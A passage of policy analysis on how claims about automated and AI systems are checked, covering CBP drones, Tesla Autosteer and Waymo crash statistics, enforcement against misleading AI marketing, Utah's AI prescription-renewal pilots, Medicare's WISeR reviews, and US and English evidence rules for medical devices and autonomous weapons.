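At the time of the audit, CBP had ten drones and a long-term plan to spend about $443 million buying, supporting and maintaining 14 more. In April 2012, during an earlier audit, CBP had told the inspector general's office that it did not intend to add drones unless a higher authority ordered it to. An outside researcher would have had only that statement to rely on, but the auditors later learned that CBP had drafted the purchase plan in February 2012 and that its contracting officer had approved it two days after the agency made the statement.

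The auditors recommended an independent study before any purchase. CBP answered that it had no contract or funding for an expansion and would buy only one aircraft, to replace a drone that had crashed in January 2014. It also said that it would not support a larger fleet until it could staff and maintain the existing one. The auditors kept the recommendation open because the planning documents still described a fleet of 24 and assumed new funding. In January 2015, the Associated Press reported that CBP still hoped to add about 14 aircraft (Caldwell, 2015, *Agency should abandon plans to buy new drones*).

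If CBP's reply was accurate, lack of money had already stalled the expansion, and the audit did not save $443 million. The auditors also suggested that crewed aircraft or ground equipment would be a better use of the money, but did not compare the costs or results of these alternatives. They would have struggled to do so for crewed aircraft, because CBP had not reported crew or overhead costs for any of its aircraft since 2005.

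### Tesla's Autosteer and the missing miles

Tesla's Autosteer steers a car while the driver supervises. In January 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, announced that the crash rate of Tesla cars had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, from 1.3 to 0.8 crashes per million miles. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, NHTSA used mileage and airbag data that Tesla had supplied for cars from model years 2014 to 2016. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicised the result, which carried extra weight because it came from a regulator.

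Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems, a small data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data. NHTSA refused, and he sued, according to The Drive. The company published his reanalysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in 2019, two years after the original announcement.

To compare crash rates before and after Autosteer, NHTSA needed to know how far each car had driven when it received the software. The records for many cars lacked that reading, so NHTSA left out miles that could have come either before or after. Autocar reports that NHTSA used mileage from only 14,791 of the 43,781 cars. Most of the omitted miles belonged to cars with the fewest recorded miles before Autosteer, so the omission inflated the "before" crash rate.

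Suppose a group of cars has 10 crashes in 10 million miles before Autosteer and 10 in 10 million miles afterwards, so Autosteer has made no difference. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the data but all the earlier crashes are counted, the "before" rate becomes 10 crashes in 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The "after" rate is still 1 per million, so the crash rate appears to fall by 40%.

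Whitfield then looked only at cars with exact mileage for both periods and found that the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag deployments per million miles. This does not prove that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars with complete records may not have been typical, and Whitfield himself doubted whether the data could be trusted. NHTSA also compared miles before and after installation, not miles with Autosteer on and off. It did not seem to separate the effect of Autosteer from that of automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which insurers' research had linked to 40% fewer frontal collisions.

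The data therefore can't show whether Autosteer made driving safer or more dangerous. When journalists asked about the reanalysis, NHTSA said it was reviewing the work with interest, according to Autocar Professional's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*.

### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes much more than Tesla or NHTSA did in 2017. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of June. It said they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

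Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark, which estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have if they drove the same distance in the same areas. It says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than this benchmark. Together with the 82% reduction, that implies about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones, or 3.8 and 0.7 per million miles.

An error in the benchmark could change the size of this reduction, but only a very large one could eliminate it. If Waymo had overstated the human crash rate by 50%, its cars would still have had about 73% fewer injury crashes. Missing mileage explained the Autosteer result, but it could not explain this one, because leaving out miles would make Waymo's crash rate look higher. Waymo would have to have claimed more than five times its true mileage for an 82% reduction to appear when there was none.

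The estimate for serious crashes depends on far fewer events, and fatal crashes are rarer still. Waymo's figures through March 2026 show 47 fewer serious-injury crashes over about 220 million miles, a 94% reduction, which implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. If chance variation in the count of three were the only source of uncertainty, the true reduction could plausibly range from about 82% to 99%.

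Waymo employees produce these comparisons, but outsiders can check parts of them. The company has to report crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes its mileage by city and its method. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The mileage is the main figure that outsiders can't easily check. A regulator could audit it by comparing the published total with the cars' odometers.

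According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore provide little evidence about rural roads or cities where Waymo has not operated. Quartz also describes the human drivers as travelling identical routes, but Waymo's *From the road* (2026) claims only that they drove in the same areas over the same period. Taxis may use busier or quieter streets than the average driver in an area. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

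Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said at least 841 people had avoided injury. It said "at least" because it assumed that each avoided crash would have injured at least one person. But the number of avoided crashes is an estimate, so the true figure could be lower than 841.

A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis can sensibly compare them with the average human driver, but that average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A sober professional in a new car with automatic braking would be harder to beat. The comparison also doesn't measure the benefit of removing the safety driver from a Waymo car. To measure that, Waymo would need to compare the same cars with and without a safety driver.

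### Presto's hidden order takers

Regulators can also punish companies for false claims. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, an AI system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how Presto told investors that the product eliminated human order taking and completed more than 95% of orders without intervention.

Investigators found that the first version of Presto's own technology needed a person for every order. The software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered the order. A later version still needed these workers for about 70% of orders. The 95% figure excluded only orders in which restaurant staff intervened, and even on that definition, the average across restaurants using Presto's own technology was 85%. One executive had warned colleagues that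 the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

Restaurants may still have benefited, because their own staff had fewer orders to take. But the figure misstated the software's level of autonomy, which misled investors about what the software could do and how much human labour Presto had to pay for.

In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto not to break the same rules again. It imposed no fine, after considering the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. By then, the misleading statements were between 20 months and three years old, and Nasdaq had already suspended trading in Presto's shares.

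### Pieces Technologies and clinical errors

Pieces Technologies sells AI that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement by the AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also advertised a critical hallucination rate of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

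The Texas attorney general concluded in September 2024 that these rates were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces paid nothing in the settlement, but for five years it must explain what its accuracy measures mean and how it calculates them, and tell customers about known limits and risks. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* adds that Pieces can hire an independent auditor instead of explaining its calculation.

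Pieces denies any wrongdoing. It says that its advertised rate relied on an independently developed scale of error severity, and that the industry has no standard scale. That is a fair point, but it also means that a hospital could not interpret the rate without knowing which errors counted as severe. The attorney general did not announce a corrected rate, so hospitals learned that the number was doubtful but did not get a replacement.

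A rate that low also takes a lot of work to prove. Although Pieces has produced millions of summaries, it would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors before it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the work would take 25,000 hours.

### Cases in 2026

Tesla advertised driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Its marketing also said the system was designed to make trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat, although the cars could not operate autonomously. A judge found the two names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV reduced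 the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to act. In February 2026, it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension (DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers from deceptive advertising, also settled cases this year:

- Air AI allegedly misled small businesses about how much they could grow and earn with its product. CFO Dive reports an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay. The operators will pay $50,000.
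- Cox Media Group and two marketing firms claimed to offer an AI service that listened to conversations through people's devices in order to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the claim was false, and the firms will pay $930,000 in total.

The SEC has charged a Texas man with raising $12.3 million from investors for fake AI trading bots, according to CoinGeek. The agency alleges that he used about $5.5 million of the money to pay investors, as in a Ponzi scheme, and it wants him to return his gains and pay penalties.

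Regulators have concentrated on whether a product does what the seller says, which is easier to establish than whether customers are better off. But the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, has objected to claims of higher productivity that rely on users' impressions instead of measurements, according to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* by Fleischaker (2026), a lawyer. The division's decisions have no legal force, but regulators and lawyers can cite them.

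### Records that nobody kept

Investigations usually come after the important decision has been made. Whitfield reanalyzed NHTSA's Autosteer figure two years after it was published. The DMV ruled on Tesla's advertising more than four years after it began investigating. CBP had run its drone program for eight years and committed about $360 million to it before the 2014 audit.

Even with access to records, auditors can't check a benefit claim if the necessary data doesn't exist. The auditors used CBP's invoices to reconstruct the cost of a flight hour in detail. But nobody had recorded the cost of surveillance per mile before the drones arrived, so the auditors could not work out whether it had fallen. For Autosteer, Tesla's data lacked the mileage at installation for many cars, and the missing figures could not be obtained through a lawsuit.

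Even with a good baseline, auditors seldom estimate what would have happened without the system. A rise in arrests along the border could reflect more people crossing, more agents on the ground or better drones. CBP could have separated these causes by flying the drones on randomly chosen days and comparing those days with the others on two measures, arrests and detections by ground equipment. The auditors could not run that comparison afterwards, because CBP would have had to plan it while the drones were flying.

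## Two government pilots: prescription renewals and Medicare payment reviews

A government running a pilot can decide in advance what to record, which CBP did not do, and what results to require before giving a system more autonomy. Two American pilots began in January 2026. In Utah, an AI system renews prescriptions, and doctors check less of its work as the pilot goes on. In six other states, companies use AI to review requests for payment by Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over.

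### Utah's three phases

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one company for a limited time, so the state can learn whether those rules should change. Doctronic needed this relief because only licensed professionals may renew prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

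A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and a chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If nothing looks wrong, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, and Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal.

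The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them.

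The office has since changed the rule for ending phase one. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, nearly all of the first 250 patients could have been taking blood-pressure pills, and the AI would then have started renewing blood thinners with no doctor's approval. If the groups are the nine drug classes on the agreement's list, doctors will now check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves on.

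The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum scores. Legion Health's similar pilot for psychiatric drugs does have minimums. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

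### The first results

The state published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, before approving the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them.

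So out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72. The first doctor would have approved about 65 of these, and about two would have satisfied neither doctor. Of the 28 cases the AI escalated, about nine didn't need a doctor.

Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both have failed Legion's first test, although the two pilots may define agreement differently. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it contained 200 renewals, for example, a 97% rate would have a confidence interval of about 94% to 99%.

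The 97% figure is also generous because the second doctor looked only at the cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the score but not lower it. The first doctor approved 91 of every 100 renewals. If a second doctor had also reviewed those 91 and questioned five of them, both doctors would have approved at most 86.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, claims that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is the right comparison, and the state's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish it. To make it fairly, two doctors would have to judge the same cases without knowing what the AI or the other doctor had decided.

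### What agreement with doctors can show

A high agreement rate is good evidence that the AI follows ordinary practice and makes few obvious mistakes. It is weaker evidence that patients are safe, because the reviewing doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the doctor reading its notes would probably have missed it too. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which wants to reach the next phase.

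The company's evidence before launch had similar limits. The agreement cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study tested a different task from renewing long-term medicines, and Doctronic's two founders were among its authors.

As with Watson for Oncology, agreement with doctors can't show a benefit. Any benefit has to come from patients getting their prescriptions sooner, or getting ones they would otherwise have gone without.

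The useful number for the next phase is how many bad renewals the doctors stop. If phase two produced the same results and each patient made one request, the AI would renew prescriptions for about 720 of 1,000 patients, and about 22 of those renewals would satisfy neither doctor. Patients could already have the medicine by the time a doctor objected. The harm might be slight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk".

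The system will also change. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it was too cautious. That would help patients, but the agreement rate would have to be measured again, because the added cases are the ones the AI had found doubtful. The state seems to see the risk. When discussing reducing this caution in its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the office said "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

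### The rule of three

By the time of the status report, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. How reassuring this is depends on the number of cases.

Suppose each renewal has a probability p of causing serious harm. The chance that n renewals in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

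Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Renewals with no serious harm | Upper limit on the rate | Serious harms this would allow in a million renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 2,400 |
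| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, and probably is for routine renewals of common drugs. But a perfect record in both phases would not show whether the system harms nobody or seriously harms 2,000 people in a million.

Even these limits hold only if someone notices the harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who ends up in an emergency room may never tell the company. If only one in ten serious harms were reported, the limit after 1,250 renewals would be 2.4% instead of 0.24%. The state could check for unreported harms by matching Doctronic's patients against hospital records.

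A phase one with no recorded harm is even weaker evidence about how safely the AI would act alone, because a doctor approved each renewal first. To learn about that, the state has to count the dangerous renewals that doctors blocked. In the third phase, at a million renewals a year, reviewing 5% would mean checking 50,000. That is plenty to estimate how often doctors disagree with the AI, but a reviewer reading the AI's notes could still miss harm that appeared later.

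Testing 300,000 renewals before relaxing review would be impractical. The better course is to limit the damage by excluding drugs for which one wrong renewal could be fatal. The state has done some of this by removing a headache medicine that contains butalbital. It also removed flecainide, the kind of heart-rhythm drug linked to more deaths in the trial that Scialli and colleagues describe.

### Benefits left for later

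At the launch, Oskowitz said that easier renewals would reduce unnecessary emergency room visits, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. None of the agreement's benchmarks measures those visits. The office said in its status report that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits" because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, once safety was better established. It had anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

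Checking safety first is sensible, but the state will decide whether to remove the doctor's approval before it knows what removing it would gain. Patients in phase one already have a service that is open all night and takes their history in their own language. Autonomy would only save them the wait for a doctor's approval and save the doctor's time. The agreement makes the time from request to pharmacy a benchmark only in phase three, when there will be no doctor-approved renewals to compare it with. Doctronic logs every step, so it could probably work out the phase one times now. If doctors typically approve a renewal within an hour, autonomy adds little for patients.

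The other promised benefit is that more people will take their medicines. Measuring that requires a comparison group, and none of the three phases includes one.

### The case for stopping and the case for going on

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. The licensing board argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five-member board overseeing the pilot had no doctors.

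The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was safe because a doctor still approved every renewal. This is a good reason not to halt phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when the AI would renew prescriptions before a doctor reviewed them.

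The board also compared the AI with how doctors should renew prescriptions, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared it with how they often do. In a memo of May 6, the office argued that many ordinary renewals get little thought. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill without the prescriber. The office is right that a new service should face the same standard as existing ones, but it admitted there is little national data on how carefully doctors review each renewal. Without an error rate for ordinary renewals in Utah, neither side can show that the AI is better or worse.

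In the memo, the office also rightly conceded to the critics that emergency doctors can examine a patient and pharmacists often know theirs, while the chatbot can do neither, and that a full medical record helps most with long-term illness. It still decided against requiring access to that record, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline. It also counted the disputed 125,000 deaths a year among the harms that better access might reduce, though it had no evidence yet that the pilot was reducing any.

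In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently. The calculations above support that. A system that agrees with doctors in 97% of a few hundred cases could still make a rare fatal error, and the doctors who agreed saw only what the AI had collected.

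In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, acknowledged the safeguards but criticised the limited evidence before launch and the lack of any planned independent evaluation. TechTarget also reports worries that the contract was unclear about who would answer for injuries, and that a vendor might greatly change its system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

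The office acted on some of this criticism. It found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed that neither limit apply to the renewal service. It has also commissioned an outside evaluation to check the company's data, set up a working group with the licensing board, and listed Mello on its healthcare advisory group.

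### First prescriptions from October 2026

Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still covered it among the state's pilots on October 9, by which time Utah had expanded beyond prescription renewals.

Nolla Health's system can issue first prescriptions for acne creams to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them, and then reviews a weekly sample. The office's published rules are stricter about the first stage, requiring two independent doctors to approve each prescription. They also require at least 95% agreement and no case in which the AI missed a condition that should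 have stopped it.

By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error leave an upper limit of 3% on the error rate. That would be alarming for blood thinners but is easier to accept for creams, which rarely do serious harm. Nolla's system must also turn away minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. It is harder to know whether the diagnosis is right, because a first prescription, unlike a renewal, doesn't start from a doctor's earlier judgment.

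Utah approved two other companies at the same time: August AI for renewals and Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy plans. All three new pilots could end up with no human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). It signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

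On November 24, the office posted a draft law for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft would sort clinical AI by what the system does before a clinician decides. Meaningful review would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's phase one would probably meet that definition, and its later phases would not.

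### Medicare's payment reviews

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a different kind of pilot in the same month. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

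A provider can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. A technology company uses AI to check the request or claim against Medicare's coverage rules. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse, so the AI has less autonomy here than Doctronic's would have in phase two.

CMS pays each company a share of the savings it attributes to the company's reviews, adjusted for quality measures. The savings are payments that Medicare would otherwise have made. They are easier to measure than patients' health, but they include money saved by unjustified refusals as well as justified ones.

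Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests for a $5,000 treatment and refuses 1,000 of them. A simple count puts the savings at $5 million. The invented figures below show what might have happened to those patients.

| What happened after the refusal | Patients | Change in Medicare spending |
|---|---|---|
| They did not need the treatment and went without | 400 | −$2.0 million |
| They needed the treatment and went without | 300 | −$1.5 million |
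| Their doctor asked again and Medicare paid | 200 | none |
| They had another treatment costing $4,000 | 100 | −$0.1 million |

Medicare spent $3.6 million less, but only $2 million of that came from avoiding unnecessary care. Another $1.5 million came from patients going without treatment they needed, which appears in the accounts as the same kind of saving. That saving may be temporary if some of those patients become sicker and need more expensive care later.

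The HHS inspector general reported in 2022 that 13% of the prior authorization requests refused by large private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme had met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample was from 2019 and did not involve WISeR, so WISeR's rate could be quite different. Meeting the coverage rules also doesn't prove that a patient would have benefited.

A company paid according to how much it saves Medicare has a reason to refuse doubtful requests. Doctronic has the opposite incentive, because it gains when its service renews more prescriptions. In both pilots, the people judging borderline cases should have no stake in the outcome.

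A fall in total spending would be weak evidence as well. CMS sharply cut the price that Medicare pays for skin substitutes in January 2026, the month WISeR began, so spending on them would have fallen even without the reviews. Comparing the six states with similar states outside the pilot would remove much of that effect, but it would not show whether the refused patients needed treatment.

CMS could check these decisions by having independent doctors judge a random sample of approved and refused requests without knowing which were which. It could also pay for a randomly chosen tenth of the requests that reviewers would have refused, then compare those patients' health with that of the patients it turned down. If the two groups did equally well, the refusals would have saved money without worsening patients' health on average. To test what the AI adds, CMS would also need to compare its results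 with those of clinicians reviewing the same kinds of request without it.

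## The evidence that current rules require

Utah and Medicare each wrote special terms for their pilots, but most systems come into use under standing rules. These rules mainly require developers to show that a system works as designed and is unlikely to cause certain harms. Few require evidence that people will be better off, and none of the main ones requires anyone to measure the marginal benefit of autonomy.

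### Medical devices in the United States

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The maker picks a similar product already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective.

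For software that reads scans, the evidence is usually accuracy on stored images, sometimes with a study of doctors reading with and without the tool. The maker doesn't have to show that patients do better with the device than without it. If the predicate did patients little good, an equivalent device may do little good too. Abulibdeh and colleagues found only three AI devices tested mainly on outcomes that matter to patients. The reasons they give include reliance on predicates, weak financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. They add that other countries often accept FDA clearance as enough, so the gap in evidence spreads beyond the United States.

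Small losses can also add up. Suppose a device finds 90% of tumours, and its successor finds 88% but is cleared because the test is too small to detect the difference. If each new maker uses the latest device as its predicate and loses another two points, the fifth successor will find only 80%. These figures are invented, and many successors are better than their predicates, but comparison with a predicate does not guarantee improvement.

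A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA weighs the device's probable benefit to health against its probable risks. In 2018, the agency used this route to authorise IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor interpreting them. The maker had tested it on 900 people at ten primary care clinics. It achieved about 87% sensitivity and 90% specificity, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

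That is better evidence than a test on stored images, because clinic staff took the photographs in the setting where they would use the device. But the study compared the device's answers with those of expert graders, so the benefit was inferred from accuracy. This was reasonable, though it assumed that patients with a positive result would go for treatment. Later eye-screening systems have used the 510(k) route, and the FDA still requires clinical accuracy data from them.

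The highest-risk devices need FDA premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Some advisory software needs no FDA review. Congress has excluded certain programs that support a clinician's decision, as long as the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

AI developers often retrain their models, but a maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, their benefits and risks, and the tests each new version must pass. For example, a maker might get approval to retrain a scan reader every year on images from new scanners, as long as its sensitivity on a reserved set of images stays above 88%.

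The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a maker probably couldn't use a plan to turn software that advises a radiologist into software that clears scans alone. The maker would probably need a new submission, which would have to cover the accuracy and safety of the new use. It would not have to show that patients do better than when the radiologist decided with the software's advice.

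### England's evidence standards

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies are worth using. In 2022, it revised its evidence standards framework for digital health technologies to cover AI. The framework sets the evidence a product needs according to what the product does and how much harm it could cause.

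Tier A covers products that save staff time or money without directly affecting patients' health, such as scheduling software. Tier B covers products that help people understand their health or communicate with clinicians. Tier C covers products that diagnose, treat or guide care. Companies need the strongest evidence for Tier C products, including studies of whether the product delivers the claimed benefit.

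NICE also expects companies in every tier to describe current care and estimate how their product would change health, costs and staff time. They should provide evidence from ordinary use, agree a plan for tracking performance over time, and define how far professionals will oversee the product. A company that claimed its sepsis alert saved lives would probably not meet these expectations with a good AUROC alone. It would need less evidence if it claimed only that the alert identified sick patients sooner.

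The framework therefore requires several parts of a complete benefit claim that the 510(k) route does not, including the comparator. But it doesn't require a company that wants to reduce the professional's role to compare two levels of oversight. It is also guidance for companies and NHS buyers, and a hospital can buy a product that doesn't meet it. Device law applies separately and mostly covers safety and performance.

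### Autonomous weapons

American military lawyers have reviewed since 1974 whether forces could lawfully use each new weapon, and testing establishes what the weapon can do (Wood and Hamilton, *Winning by the Rules*, 2026). Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if a person supervises it and can stop it. No agreed international definition exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

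Many weapons don't need senior approval. The main exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. AI guidance that steers a drone to a target its pilot has chosen would qualify. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. These weapons still have to pass legal review and testing. Software that suggests targets for people to approve, such as Maven, also doesn't need senior approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

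For weapons that do need approval, three officials must agree before formal development, and three must agree before fielding (making the weapon available for operations). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

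Before development, the officials must verify that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must stay within the time and area its commanders intend, or else stop or get further instructions. The design and the planned use must account for risks to "non-targets", and the developer needs a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

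Before the military fields the weapon, testers must have assessed its reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat it. They must have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behavior. Officials also check that the legal review is complete, that operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

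This standard is demanding in some ways. The approval covers particular algorithms, targets and environments, and a weapon that differs substantially from the approved version needs two new approvals. The Air Force program, for example, failed with an overhead sensor. If an armed force had approved it for use only at a slanting angle, the change to an overhead angle might have required another review.

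But the directive does not require an estimate of how many civilians the weapon would kill, or a comparison with a weapon that people control. It describes minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. Suppose an autonomous drone killed four civilians per 100 strikes and a remotely piloted one killed two. Officials could approve the autonomous drone if its toll was lawful and consistent with commanders' intentions. The Pentagon's testing director sets standards for collecting data after a weapon is fielded. Those standards could cover civilian deaths, but the directive doesn't require it.

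The law of war comes closer to requiring a comparison. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains that attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. But that duty applies to each attack, and a commander can't compare two weapons' risks to civilians if nobody has measured them. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may not reliably predict how a weapon will behave in another.

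#### Changes in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) states that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but it doesn't require anyone to measure this claimed benefit. It orders agencies to test for confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability.

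The update was due by September 3, but Wood and Hamilton still cited the existing directive on September 23, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. They favour faster reviews but doubt that cutting bureaucracy alone can provide them, because testing a machine-learning system can take longer than developing its next version.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in June whether 90 days left enough time to analyse how the changes might endanger American troops, including through friendly fire. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, both the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill included provisions on the directive, but it was uncertain whether the provisions would become law.

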